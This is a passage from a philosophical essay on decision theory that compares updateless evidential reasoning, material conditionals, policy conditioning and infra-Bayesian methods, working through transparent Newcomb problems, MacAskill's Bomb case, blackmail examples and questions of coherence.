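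Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019), in *Learning From Conditionals*, favour D(P‖Q) for messages like this one, partly because it also minimises expected inaccuracy by a standard scoring rule. But if the message makes the conditional certain, they recommend conditioning on the material conditional, and say that D(P‖Q) gives the same result, which is true only if one takes the limit as in construction 3. Under their combined advice, Judy's probability of being in Red Territory therefore stays at 1/2 when the odds are a million to one, then drops to 1/3 when the message is certain.

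### The box problem worked three ways

Suppose the agent splits its prior evenly between OT and TT, and the predictor errs 1% of the time under the standard rule. Before looking, the agent has these probabilities:

| Sight and act | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| B full, one-box | 0.495 | $1,000,000 |
| B full, two-box | 0.005 | $1,001,000 |
| B empty, two-box | 0.5 | $1,000 |

Conditioning on the whole policy gives the figures from the earlier table, $990,010 for OT and $11,000 for TT.

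The material conditional "if B is full, I one-box" rules out only the second row. Dividing what remains by its total probability gives

(0.495 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $1,000) / 0.995 ≈ $497,990.

"If B is full, I two-box" rules out the first row instead, which gives

(0.005 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000) / 0.505 ≈ $10,901.

Construction 2 keeps the chance of a full box at one half in both cases. One-boxing is then worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $500,500, and two-boxing is worth 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000.

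| What the agent conditions on | Chance of a full B if it one-boxes | Value of one-boxing | Chance of a full B if it two-boxes | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole policy | 99% | $990,010 | 1% | $11,000 |
| Material conditional | 49.7% | $497,990 | 1.0% | $10,901 |
| Construction 2 | 50% | $500,500 | 50% | $501,000 |

An agent that uses Construction 2 therefore two-boxes, even though it never updates on seeing the money. It believes that its response to a full box has no bearing on whether it will see one, which is false when a predictor has examined that response.

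Conditioning on the material conditional favors one-boxing, but the expected payoff is $497,990, only about half what an agent with OT can expect. The statement "either B is not full, or I one-box" is true whenever B is empty, and agents with TT usually find B empty, so after conditioning on it the agent still assigns a 49.7% probability to having TT.

The material conditional also recommends one-boxing for a bad reason. Each conditional rules out some of the cases in which the box is full, so the agent loses least by ruling out the act it was already unlikely to perform on seeing a full box. With an even prior, 99% of full boxes go to agents who one-box, so ruling out two-boxing removes very few of these cases. But if the prior probability of OT is only 0.5%, most full boxes go to agents with TT because of the predictor's errors. One-boxing is then worth about $5,995 and two-boxing about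 $11,000, so the agent two-boxes. The recommendation changes at a prior probability for OT of about 1%. Conditioning on the whole policy gives the same values for any prior that gives both policies some probability.

### With a perfect predictor

If the error rate is zero, the prior assigns probability 1/2 to a full box followed by one-boxing, 1/2 to an empty box followed by two-boxing, and 0 to a full box followed by two-boxing.

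| What the agent conditions on | Value of one-boxing on a full B | Value of two-boxing on a full B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole policy | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Material conditional | $500,500 | $1,000 |
| Construction 2 | $500,500 | undefined |

The agent can condition on the material conditional "If B is full, I two-box" because it is true in half the cases. Doing so removes every case with a full box and leaves the one where B is empty and the agent gets $1,000.

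To suppose two-boxing under construction 2, the agent has to move all the probability of a full box onto a full box followed by two-boxing. It can do this, but the prior rules out that combination and contains no information about the payoff that would follow. Every way of dividing the probability among possible payoffs diverges equally from the prior, so minimising the divergence doesn't determine how to divide it. If the agent uses the rules to fill in that two-boxing on a full box pays $1,001,000, the value is again $501,000, and the agent two-boxes.

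OO and OT still tie in all three calculations. If the agent is certain that it has one of these two policies, both material conditionals about an empty box are already certain, so conditioning on them changes nothing, and construction 2 gives the empty box zero weight.

### An agent who dislikes rain

Suppose an agent dislikes rain as much as losing $100. If it rains, the agent can stand on its head, which it dislikes as much as losing another $10. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and, if it rains, a 1% chance that it will stand on its head. Should it adopt the rule "if it rains, I stand on my head"?

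The material conditional removes the cases in which it rains and the agent stays on its feet, which have probability 0.495. The probability of rain falls to

0.005 / (0.005 + 0.5) ≈ 1%.

The rule then has an expected cost of about $1.09. The opposite rule, "if it rains, I stay on my feet", leaves the probability of rain at 49.7% and has an expected cost of about $49.75. The agent therefore plans to stand on its head to make rain unlikely.

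Construction 2 leaves the probability of rain at one half. The headstand rule then costs $55 and the opposite rule costs $50, so the agent doesn't stand on its head. Conditioning on the whole policy gives the same figures if the policy is independent of the weather. If people who stand on their heads in the rain tended to live in deserts, the policy would be evidence of dry weather, and updateless EDT would take that into account.

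The material conditional can also lead to the wrong choice when the observation is good news. In *The Happy Dance Problem*, a follow-up to Garrabrant's post, an agent has an even chance of receiving $1,000. If it gets the money, it can do an embarrassing dance, which lowers the value of the outcome to $900. The agent expects to dance 80% of the time when it gets the money. Conditioning on "if I get the money, I dance" gives an expected value of $400, and conditioning on "if I get the money, I don't dance" gives about $167. The agent therefore dances, although dancing has no effect on whether it gets the money. If the chance of getting the money is held at one half, the expected value is $450 with dancing and $500 without.

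A commenter on *The Happy Dance Problem* objects that an agent who reasons well would not expect to dance. The reply is that self-knowledge doesn't remove the difficulty. If the agent is certain that it will dance, conditioning on not dancing rules out every case with money, so dancing looks better and the expectation confirms itself. Certainty that it won't dance confirms itself in the same way. To compare the two expectations and pick the better one, the agent would need to know what would happen under each, which a single probability distribution doesn't contain.

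### Why the sight, the act and the payoff are not enough

Of the three calculations, only conditioning on the whole policy leads the agent both to one-box when it sees the predictor's full box and to stay on its feet in the rain. A cleverer construction using the same limited information would not help.

Suppose a fair coin, rather than a predictor, determines whether B is full. The agent thinks there is a 99% chance that it has OT and a 1% chance that it has TT, and the coin is independent of which it has. The probability is 0.495 that the agent finds B full and one-boxes, 0.005 that it finds B full and two-boxes, and 0.5 that it finds B empty and two-boxes. These outcomes have the same probabilities and payoffs in the predictor's problem.

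In the coin's problem, OT is worth $500,500 and TT is worth $501,000, so leaving the $1,000 behind loses money on average. In the predictor's problem, the values are $990,010 and $11,000. Any method that uses only the joint probabilities of sights, acts and payoffs must recommend the same policy in both problems, so its recommendation is the less profitable one in one of them. The material conditional leads to one-boxing in both, and construction 2 leads to two-boxing in both. *The Happy Dance Problem* likewise observes that the distribution contains too little information to distinguish the two kinds of case.

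The two problems differ in what agents who find B empty would have done with a full box. In the predictor's problem, 99% of these agents would have two-boxed, compared with only 1% in the coin's problem.

### Treating the policy as a fact

*The Happy Dance Problem* proposes including such facts in the agent's probabilities through "observation counterfactuals," which are statements about what the agent's code does on different inputs. An example is "My code returns 'one-box' on the input 'full'." If B is full, this statement implies that the agent one-boxes. It can be true or false when B is empty, whereas the material conditional is then automatically true.

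In the rain example, conditioning on such a statement removes rainy and dry cases in equal proportion, so the probability of rain stays at one half. In the predictor's problem, the predictor has checked the code, so the statement is correlated with a full box, and conditioning on it raises the probability of a full box to 99%.

Eva and colleagues make a similar move in a different debate. Sarah hears that if it rains tomorrow, she and her sister can't have drinks at a hotel with a view of the sunset. Conditioning on the material conditional lowers her probability of rain, which seems absurd. They reply that Sarah also learns that something, such as a wedding party, will prevent the sisters from sitting inside. This reason is independent of the weather and, together with what she already knows, makes the conditional true. Conditioning on it leaves her probability of rain unchanged. For an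 agent choosing its own response, the policy is the reason the conditional holds, but in the transparent problem this reason is not independent of the observation.

Demski and colleagues build the idea into their definition of updateless choice. On seeing o, their agent picks the act a with the highest value of

E[U | my policy assigns a to o],

using the prior. With a probability of one quarter on each of the four policies and a 1% error rate, one-boxing on a full box is worth $990,005, the average for OO and OT. Two-boxing is worth $10,505, the average for TO and TT. The agent gets the benefit of policy reasoning without comparing complete policies.

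Like Dai's original theory, this method can fail when the best choice for one entry depends on the others. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent gets $10 for pressing a green button twice or $5 for pressing a red one twice, and loses its memory between presses. It may settle for red because it expects to have pressed red the first time.

It is also unclear where the correlation between the policy and the observation comes from. *The Happy Dance Problem* says that simply writing down the probabilities of everything given each policy is cheating, because the question was how to condition on a policy. It admits that observation counterfactuals are almost as mysterious. MacDermott and colleagues are more optimistic. They treat the agent's decision rule as another variable and argue that updateless EDT, unlike functional decision theory, needs only that variable's correlations with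 the others.

But an agent can't always learn these correlations by watching other people. If it watches a thousand strangers play once each, its records of what they saw, did and won look the same whether a predictor or a coin flip decides if the box is filled. Watching the same people play repeatedly would help, provided that their policies stay the same. Someone who one-boxes on a full box finds B full in 99% of rounds with a predictor, but in only half of them with a coin.

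### Does time consistency help?

Everitt and colleagues use time consistency to rule out most plans of this kind for their policy-evidential agent, because the improbable act would usually not be the best one once it rained.

They need the requirement because their agent supposes that the actual history will be consistent with its plan, and a history without rain is consistent with any plan for what to do if it rains. The agent is therefore conditioning on material conditionals, one for each situation in which it might have to act. Time consistency limits which plans the agent may consider, but it doesn't change what the agent conditions on.

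Some plans pass the test and still distort the agent's beliefs. Suppose an agent owns a black umbrella and a slightly better red one, but its prior gives it only a 1% chance of taking the red one if it rains. It has nothing to decide on dry days. Taking the red umbrella is the best act when it rains, so the plan to take it is time-consistent. But when the agent supposes this plan, it lowers its probability of rain from one half to about 1%. If someone then offers the agent insurance that costs $10 and pays $100 if it rains, the agent declines because it values the insurance at about 99 cents, when it is actually worth $50. The error would be smaller if the prior had given the red umbrella a higher probability, since the material conditional rules out little when the planned act was already likely.

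Requiring time consistency also excludes plans that updateless EDT recommends, including one-boxing on a full box. Every plan except TT (two-boxing whatever the agent sees) prescribes one-boxing after at least one observation, where two-boxing would pay $1,000 more, so only TT is time-consistent. At a 1% error rate, this restriction lowers the agent's expected payoff by $979,010.

Standing on one's head in the rain and leaving $1,000 behind in front of a full box both look like mistakes once the observation has arrived, so a test applied at that point rejects both. An updateless evidentialist who rejects the headstand because it is not time-consistent would therefore have to give up one-boxing on a full box too. But unlike the plan to stand on one's head if it rains, which has no effect on the weather, the plan to one-box affects the chance of seeing a full box.

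### Conditioning every instance at once

Garrabrant noticed that construction 2 seems to fail in the transparent problem and suggested a repair. The agent could treat the predictor's model of it as a second instance of itself and apply the construction to both instances. Each instance would still believe its own act cannot change the probability of its own observation, but the model's act could change the probability of what the real agent sees.

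Suppose the predictor shows its model a full box and follows the result, with a 1% error rate. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The agent supposes that every instance one-boxes given a full box.
2. The model certainly sees a full box, so it one-boxes.
3. The predictor therefore fills the real B with probability 0.99.
4. If the real B is full, the real agent one-boxes too. If it is empty, the real agent two-boxes as before. The value is $990,010.

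If the agent supposes that every instance two-boxes, the same calculation gives $11,000, so the agent one-boxes. In the rain example, no instance of the agent influences the weather, so the probability of rain stays at one half and the agent stays on its feet. The repaired construction therefore agrees with conditioning on the whole policy in both problems. Unlike the argument that the agent might be the predictor's model, it does not require the agent to be unsure which instance it is.

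Garrabrant found the repair unsatisfying because the agent has to know in advance where all its copies are, but it may not need to be certain of where they are. Let c be the probability that the predictor's forecast contains an instance of the agent, and suppose that if the forecast doesn't contain one, the agent treats the chance of a full box as fixed at one half. If the agent considers these two cases separately, one-boxing gains $979,010 in the first and loses $500 in the second, so it should one-box if c is above about 1 in 2,000. It still has to recognise what would count as an instance.

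*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines how far predictions can be represented as simulations, whether or not any simulation takes place. The paper considers a causal decision theorist who is unsure whether it is the real agent, but the question of how far predictions can be represented as simulations also matters for Garrabrant's repair.

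They model a fallible predictor as one that sometimes simulates the agent and otherwise fills the box at random. For a predictor that is right 75% of the time, each happens half the time. A predictor with a 1% error rate simulates the agent 98% of the time.

More complicated kinds of dependence may require several simulations. In one of their examples, a woman who cooperates with probability p thinks that her twin will cooperate with probability

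F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

This would happen if the twin ran three independent simulations of her, followed the majority with probability 5/6, and did the opposite with probability 1/6. Simulations of this kind can reproduce the dependence exactly only if it is a certain type of polynomial. If it is merely continuous, they can approximate it as closely as one likes.

Discontinuous dependence is harder. Suppose a predictor fills B only for agents who are certain to one-box, so it leaves B empty for an agent who one-boxes with probability 99%. A predictor that ran 100 independent simulations and required all of them to one-box would fill B for that agent about 37% of the time. Cooper and colleagues report that for some discontinuous dependences, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief always makes causal decision theory compatible with the best policy.

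These limits do not affect a choice among OO, OT, TO and TT, because none of the four involves randomising, so one simulation with an occasional random forecast is enough. But whoever sets up the problem must also decide what the simulated instance sees. If it sees an empty box, the agent learns nothing about the forecast by supposing that every instance one-boxes given a full box, and it two-boxes as under construction 2 alone. To specify correctly what the instance sees, the agent has to know that the predictor's forecast depends on its response to a full box. An agent that knows this already has the correlation it needs to condition on its policy directly.

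## Policies that order a loss at an observation they rule out

Under the standard rule, an agent that would take only box B if it is full loses nothing by planning to take both boxes if B is empty. Under other rules for filling B, that plan is very expensive. The best policy is then to leave the $1,000 behind if B is empty, though agents with that policy almost never see an empty B.

### The strict rule

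Under the strict rule, the predictor fills B if and only if it predicts that the agent will one-box whatever it sees. Only agents with OO meet this condition, and the error rate is now the probability that the predictor misjudges whether an agent meets it.

| Policy | Chance of a full B, 1% error rate | Payoff, 1% error rate | Payoff, perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OO | 99% | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
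| OT | 1% | $10,990 | $1,000 |
| TO | 1% | $10,010 | $0 |
| TT | 1% | $11,000 | $1,000 |

OT was the best policy under the standard rule with a 1% error rate, but here it is worth slightly less than TT. An agent that changes from OO to OT gains $1,000 whenever it finds B empty, but its chance of finding B full falls from 99% to 1%, so its average payoff falls by $979,010.

All of OO's $990,000 comes from games in which B is full. In one game in 100, the predictor is wrong, and the agent takes only B, which is empty, and leaves $1,000 in the other box. OO is still the best policy at any error rate below 49.95%.

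### The matching rule

Under the matching rule, the predictor only has to make the content of B fit the act that follows, so B must be full if the agent then one-boxes and empty if the agent then two-boxes. The table shows which contents fit each policy.

| Policy | Does a full B fit? | Does an empty B fit? | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OO | yes | no | $1,000,000 |
| OT | yes | yes | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
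| TO | no | no | no prediction can come true |
| TT | no | yes | $1,000 |

Only OO guarantees the million, because if the predictor left B empty, an agent with OO would one-box and prove the prediction wrong. An agent with OT has no such guarantee, since it will confirm whichever prediction the predictor makes. The forum post *[LINK] Counterfactual Strategies* says that unless you commit to taking a visibly empty box alone, Omega (the predictor) can consistently give you less money.

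Let g be the probability that the predictor fills B for an agent with OT. OT is then worth $1,000 + $999,000g. Meacham's "stingy" predictor has g = 0, and Everitt and colleagues value OT at $500,500, which corresponds to g = 1/2. Even at g = 99.9%, OT is worth $999 less than OO. The predictor's past accuracy doesn't help estimate g, because every prediction about an agent with OT comes true.

### Bomb

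*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (William MacAskill, 2019) describes a case in which the loss is fatal. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free but contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if they take it. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent, then put a bomb in Left if she predicted that the agent would take Right, and nothing if she predicted Left. Her failure rate is one in a trillion trillion, and she left a note explaining that she predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

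According to MacAskill, causal and evidential decision theory recommend Right, while functional decision theory recommends Left. Updateless EDT also recommends Left, provided the prediction was about what the agent would do on seeing a bomb.

A commenter on the post points out that the original description doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. If it sees no bomb, it takes Left. A real bomb then means the predictor made one of her very rare mistakes, and updateless theories also recommend Right. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* removes the ambiguity by having the predictor forecast what the agent does on seeing a bomb. Since everyone takes Left when there is no bomb, this version works like the strict rule, and Left is safe only for agents who would take it whatever they saw.

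Suppose losing a sum of money D would be as bad for the agent as burning to death. A policy of taking Left even after seeing a bomb costs D/10²⁴ on average, while a policy of paying for Right costs almost exactly $100. Left is therefore the better policy unless D is more than $10²⁶. If D is $10 billion, the policy of taking Left costs a hundred-trillionth of a dollar on average.

If the simulated agent also sees a bomb, an agent looking at a bomb can't be sure that it isn't the simulated one. The same commenter notes that an agent who cares only about its own fate should then take Right, because Left will kill it if it is real, and its choice doesn't affect it if it is simulated.

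A causal reasoner who cares about the real agent makes whichever choice it expects agents like itself to make. If it expects them to take Left, then a real agent almost never sees a bomb, so a reasoner who sees one is almost certainly the simulation, and taking Left saves the real agent $100. If it expects them to take Right, the real agent sees a bomb too, so the reasoner's chance of being real is about one half. It then takes Right, because saving $100 is not worth so high a chance of burning to death.

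### The case against following the policy

MacAskill appeals to Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that an agent who knows the state of the world and the payoff of each act should choose the act with the highest payoff. In Bomb, the agent knows that Left means death and Right costs $100. In front of an empty box under the strict rule, it knows that it can have $1,000 or nothing. Calculating what a predictor might have done is useful when the agent doesn't know what the predictor did, but in these cases the agent can see what it did.

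One objection is that nobody should be completely certain of anything about the world. MacAskill replies that an agent is certain of whatever counts as its evidence, and that a similar principle would cover near-certainty.

One-boxing in front of a full box also violates Guaranteed Payoffs, because the agent turns down a certain $1,001,000 for a certain $1,000,000. Defenders of the second view already accept that loss, but in that case the agent at least leaves with the million its policy was meant to secure. In front of an empty box, an agent with OO gives up $1,000 and leaves with nothing.

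Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), makes a similar case using blackmail. Suppose you can pay a blackmailer $1, once, to prevent a disclosure that would ruin you. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and you will never be in this position again. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz finds this irrelevant to someone who has already received the threat, since they can no longer avoid being blackmailed.

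Whether refusing is the better policy depends on the stakes and on how accurately the blackmailer predicts. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing beats paying only if the blackmailer misjudges fewer than about one person in a million. With a 1% error rate, refusing would cost $10,000 on average and paying would cost 99 cents, so even an updateless agent would pay.

Schwarz also objects that in such cases the theory evaluates an act only by scenarios in which the agent does not perform it. The same is true under the strict rule. One-boxing on an empty box earns nothing, and the whole argument for it comes from games in which the box is full.

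Defenders answer that agents with the recommended policy end up richer. Schwarz replies that this depends on which agents one compares. Among agents who see that box B is full, those who take both boxes get $1,000 more, as do those who take both among agents who see that it is empty. One-boxers end up richer only if the comparison also counts how often each kind of agent finds B full. Schwarz thinks a better test is which theory gives better results across many decision problems, however the agents came to face them, but concedes that this can't be proved to someone who prefers the other test.

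MacAskill instead evaluates dispositions and acts separately, by their effects. An engineer building an agent to succeed under the strict rule should give it OO. If that agent finds B empty, leaving the $1,000 behind is still the wrong act, even though it results from the best disposition. Someone who holds this view can accept every figure in the strict rule's table and still reject the advice to one-box.

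### Replies, and how they fare when the predictor cannot err

One reply is that agents with the recommended policy almost never suffer the loss. If ten billion people who would all take Left each faced Bomb once a second for a year, the chance that any of them would see a bomb would be about one in three million. Under the strict rule with a 1% error rate, the loss is more frequent but small, averaging $10 a game.

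A commenter on Schwarz's review extends this reply to perfect predictors, arguing that the situations in which functional decision theory does worse than causal decision theory are then, with one exception, logically impossible and so shouldn't count against it. Schwarz answers that the examples were always about fallible predictors. The reply is also weaker when the predictor is perfect. With a fallible predictor, an agent with OO that finds B empty can regard itself as the one unlucky case in 100 that its policy allowed for. With a perfect predictor, the policy allowed for no such cases, so an agent that finds B empty has learned that the calculation behind its policy assumed something false.

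Defenders also point out that the predictor responds to the whole policy. An agent can't secure a full box while secretly planning to take both boxes if it is empty, because that plan is OT and the predictor treats it that way. This explains why the second letter matters before the agent looks, but it is less helpful in explaining why it matters afterwards. If the predictor is perfect and follows the strict rule, an empty box shows that the agent does not have OO. Leaving the $1,000 behind cannot change that and would only show that the agent has TO, the one policy that pays nothing. If the predictor has a 1% error rate instead, an agent that sees an empty box but is very confident of having OO can conclude that the predictor misjudged it.

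In a comment on MacAskill's post, Abram Demski objects to judging a theory only by the rare case in which it does badly. Demski argues that a decision problem should come with a "construction", which specifies how agents get into the situation. A theory should be judged by how its followers do across all the cases the construction can produce, weighted by their probabilities before the agent observes anything. The description of Bomb includes a failure rate, so its construction includes the far more common case in which an agent who would take Left finds no bomb.

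MacAskill argues that judging by the prior gives absurd results in ordinary life. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but found after tasting both that you prefer hummus. Avocado looks better by your prior, yet you should obviously choose hummus. Demski replies that we should use the prior to rank policies, and the best policy is to eat whichever sandwich you turn out to like. Updating and updateless choice therefore recommend the same sandwich in this example, whereas they recommend different actions in Bomb.

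With a perfect predictor, no construction can put an agent with OO in front of an empty box under the strict rule. Demski says that in such cases the construction "simply breaks", and that this can be a point in a theory's favour because its followers never face the bad situation. But a standard that judges agents only in situations the construction can produce offers no guidance to an agent that finds itself in any other situation.

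### If the box really is empty

Suppose an agent that believed its policy was OO finds B empty. On the second view, if the predictor is fallible, the agent should take the empty box and accept the loss as the price of a policy worth $990,000. On the first view, it should take the $1,000.

If the predictor was supposed to be perfect, the agent has to give up one of its beliefs, as the third view says. It should then take both boxes, unless it would also one-box on seeing a full box and thinks there is more than a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is the predictor's model.

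"If B is empty, something has gone wrong, so take both boxes" is good advice for an agent already in front of the empty box, but an agent that adopts it in advance loses the million. The advice is the policy OT, and a perfect predictor following the strict rule leaves B empty for every agent with that policy. So an agent can get the million only if it would leave the $1,000 behind even after discovering that its understanding of the situation was wrong.

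### A condition for fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that their theory does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in the problem at hand. Schwarz objects that "fair" has no independent, neutral meaning here. A causal decision theorist could call even the closed-box problem unfair, since the outcome also depends on what is already in the box.

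A more precise proposal is that outcomes in a fair problem never depend on what the agent would do at an observation of probability zero. Two policies that differ only at an observation that one of them rules out should then produce the same results.

With a perfect predictor, both the standard rule and the strict rule fail this test. Under the standard rule, TT gets $1,000 and OT gets $1,000,000, although they differ only in their response to a full box, which agents with TT never see. Under the strict rule, OO gets $1,000,000 and OT does not, although they differ only in their response to an empty box, which agents with OO never see.

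Both rules pass at any positive error rate, because both observations then have nonzero probability under each policy. MacAskill's Bomb example also passes, since its predictor can err, so defenders of functional decision theory can't use the proposal to dismiss it as unfair.

### Pseudocausality

Infra-Bayesianism, a framework developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, provides an exact condition of this kind. In an interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy explains that the framework is for agents in a world too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe fully. A world that contains a predictor is an example, because an agent cannot completely model something that is modelling it.

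An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a single probability distribution, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is, in the simplest case, a set of distributions whose members the agent assigns no probabilities. For each policy, the agent calculates the expected payoff under the distribution that is worst for that policy, then picks the policy with the highest result.

*Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, a post in their series, calls the condition *pseudocausality*. Let Θ(π) be the set of distributions over possible histories that the hypothesis allows if the agent has policy π. A history here is a sequence of observations and acts. Leaving out a constant that records value already settled, the condition is:

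if m is in Θ(π), and every history with positive probability under m is consistent with π′, then m is also in Θ(π′).

In other words, if a course of events would never reveal whether the agent had π or π′, the hypothesis must allow it under both policies. The table applies this to a perfect predictor and lists what B can hold for each policy.

| Rule | OO | OT | TO | TT | Pseudocausal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
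| Standard | full | full | empty | empty | no |
| Strict | full | empty | empty | empty | no |
| Matching | full | full or empty | neither | empty | yes |

In the post's own example, which uses the standard rule, an agent with TT finds B empty and two-boxes. An agent with OT would also two-box if it found B empty, so the condition requires this outcome to be possible for OT, but the rule guarantees OT a full box. Under the strict rule, the outcome "B is full and the agent one-boxes" is possible for OO and consistent with OT, but impossible for OT.

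The matching rule passes because it restricts only which contents can go with which acts. It would fail if it also specified what agents with OT always find, so it has to leave that to the predictor's discretion. Kosoy and Appel's framework also requires every policy to have at least one possible outcome, so the problem must exclude agents with TO. Giving those agents an empty box would not help, because "B is empty and the agent one-boxes" is also consistent with OO. That outcome would then have to be possible for OO too, and OO would no longer guarantee the million.

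### The Nirvana device

Pseudocausality matters because of how Kosoy and Appel turn a problem about policies into a set of ordinary environments, one for each policy the predictor might attribute to the agent. If the agent ever acts contrary to the attributed policy, it goes to "Nirvana", an imaginary outcome with infinite reward that ends the history. The agent judges each policy by its worst case, so it can disregard any environment with a positive chance of Nirvana. This removes every false prediction that the agent has some chance of refuting.

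Under the standard rule with a 1% error rate, a predictor that attributes TT to an agent with OT usually leaves B empty, and the agent two-boxes as predicted. But one time in 100 the predictor fills B by mistake, and the agent one-boxes, contradicting the prediction. That gives this environment infinite expected value, so it can't be the worst case. That leaves only the environment with the correct prediction, where OT is worth the usual $990,010. In the same way, OO is worth $990,000 under the strict rule and is the best policy there.

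If the predictor never errs, the agent with OT always finds B empty in the environment that attributes TT to it. It two-boxes every time and never gets to show that it would leave the $1,000 if B were full. The worst cases are then as follows.

| Policy | Standard rule | Strict rule | Matching rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OO | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| OT | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| TO | $0 | $0 | excluded |
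| TT | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The zeros for OO come from a predictor that wrongly attributes TO to the agent and leaves B empty. The agent one-boxes, just as an agent with TO would, and gets nothing. Under the standard and strict rules, OT and TT therefore tie for best, and the agent has no reason to prefer a policy that would get the million. Under the matching rule, it chooses OO, because it assumes the predictor would use its discretion against OT.

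The post distinguishes two kinds of problem with a perfect predictor. The device fails when the agent has to accept a loss in a good situation to make that situation possible, as when it one-boxes on a full box. It works when the agent makes a bad situation worse to make it impossible. A perfect version of Bomb is of the second kind. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take Right, a bomb appears, and the agent can refute the prediction by taking Left. So an infra-Bayesian agent plans to take Left. (Read literally, pseudocausality fails here too, because "no bomb, takes Left" is consistent with a policy of taking Right on seeing a bomb. Adding that outcome to the policy's set doesn't affect its worst case, which is still a $100 loss.)

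The strict rule involves both kinds of sacrifice. An agent with OO can refute a false prediction about how it would respond to an empty box, because that prediction produces an empty box, but it cannot refute a false prediction about how it would respond to a full box.

A commenter on *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* asks whether the Nirvana device is just evidential decision theory (EDT) with zero credence in wrong predictions. Their recommendations are the same when the box is closed. But when the boxes are visible and the predictor is perfect, updateless EDT assigns zero probability to every wrong prediction, while the Nirvana device eliminates only those that the agent could show to be wrong.

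The post also mentions a mathematically neater version in which Nirvana is worth only the maximum ordinary reward, but notes that this may be too little when the agent is unlikely to have a chance to refute the prediction. In a single game under the standard rule with a 1% error rate, Nirvana would have to be worth more than $98,902,000 to keep OT's worst case at $990,010. If it were worth the maximum ordinary reward of $1,001,000, that worst case would fall to $11,000, the same as for TT.

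The post proposes handling perfect predictors by letting an event count as "possible" even when its probability is zero, so that any possible route to Nirvana is still infinitely good. The agent can then disregard every false prediction, including those it has no real chance of exposing. This restores the updateless values. OO and OT tie at $1,000,000 under the standard rule, and only OO gets the million under the strict rule. Another option is to leave out Nirvana and specify directly what happens under each policy. Kosoy and Appel prove that when there is only one such specification, their agent chooses exactly as updateless decision theory does. Failing pseudocausality therefore means that a problem cannot be represented in one particular way, which is not by itself a reason to call the problem unfair or incoherent.

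Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) have since built a working infra-Bayesian agent, described in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. They let its hypotheses depend directly on its policy, and told it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. The open box held $1, and the closed box, B, held $10 if the predictor expected one-boxing. The agent one-boxed whenever the predictor was more than 55% accurate. They did not test a version with transparent boxes. When B is closed, the agent always gets to make the choice that the predictor tried to forecast, so a false prediction can't stop it from proving the predictor wrong.

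## Whether these cases show that updateless evidential reasoning is incoherent

Worsnip's *What is (in)coherence?* treats coherence as a matter of how a person's attitudes fit together. To show that updateless EDT is incoherent, a critic therefore has to find beliefs, preferences or choices that clash with each other. Leaving $1,000 behind when the other box is empty may be a mistake, but the low payoff alone doesn't establish such a clash.

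Updateless evidential reasoning might be incoherent in four separate ways. The agent's beliefs might conflict after it observes something its policy rules out, its plan might conflict with its later preferences, it might accept conflicting trades, or its instructions for the rest of its life might conflict. The conflicts involving later preferences and trades can arise even when the policy rules out no observations.

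### Having no beliefs about the empty box

Suppose an agent is certain that it has OT and that a perfect predictor follows the standard rule, but then finds B empty. Every probability conditional on what it now knows is 0/0. The objection is that an agent without defined beliefs can't be coherent.

An updateless agent doesn't need those beliefs to choose, because it only has to look up its policy's entry for an empty box. But it may need them to work out why B is empty, or to tell the next player whether to trust the predictor. The policy could include an entry for what to tell the next player, but expected utility wouldn't determine which answer to include. The agent is certain beforehand that it will never have to answer, so warning the next player and lying to them have the same expected utility.

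One version of cohesive decision theory does need the beliefs in order to choose. Meacham offers it as a rule that depends only on the agent's current state. It replaces the agent's initial beliefs with its current opinion about what they were:

CoEU₂(CS) = Σ cr(ic) × [Σ ic(w : CS) × u(w)].

Here cr(ic) is the probability the agent now gives to having started with the beliefs ic, and u is its current utility function. If an empty box leaves cr undefined, the value of every strategy is undefined too.

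Savage's and Jeffrey's theories, the standard models of rational choice, leave different gaps here. Savage calls an event null if changing the outcomes of acts in that event never changes the agent's preferences. Given a null event, the agent is indifferent between all acts. Savage's agent therefore still has preferences in front of the empty box, but is indifferent between getting $1,000 and getting nothing.

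Richard Jeffrey's theory, the usual formal version of EDT, assigns a desirability V to propositions. Huttegger and Rothfus (2021), in *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice*, give its central rule for two propositions that cannot both be true and that each have positive probability:

V(X or Y) = P(X | X or Y) × V(X) + P(Y | X or Y) × V(Y).

The proposition "I have OT and B is empty" has probability zero, so the rule does not apply to it and Jeffrey's theory leaves its desirability undefined. An agent that follows the theory therefore has no preferences about it.

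Updating theories also have this gap, and it is more serious for them. An updating agent that is certain it has TT and then sees the million needs conditional values to decide what to do, but those values are undefined. An updateless agent with the same certainty still has its table. The gap arises for either kind of agent when it is certain of both its own policy and the predictor.

Undefined values can even help evidentialists. In a case from Gibbard and Harper, Death has predicted which of two cities a man will visit and is very probably waiting there. A causal agent that supposes it will go to Aleppo prefers Damascus, and vice versa, so its decision is unstable. Meacham points out that EDT avoids this instability because the value of going to Damascus, given that one goes to Aleppo, is undefined.

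### When the plan and the later preference disagree

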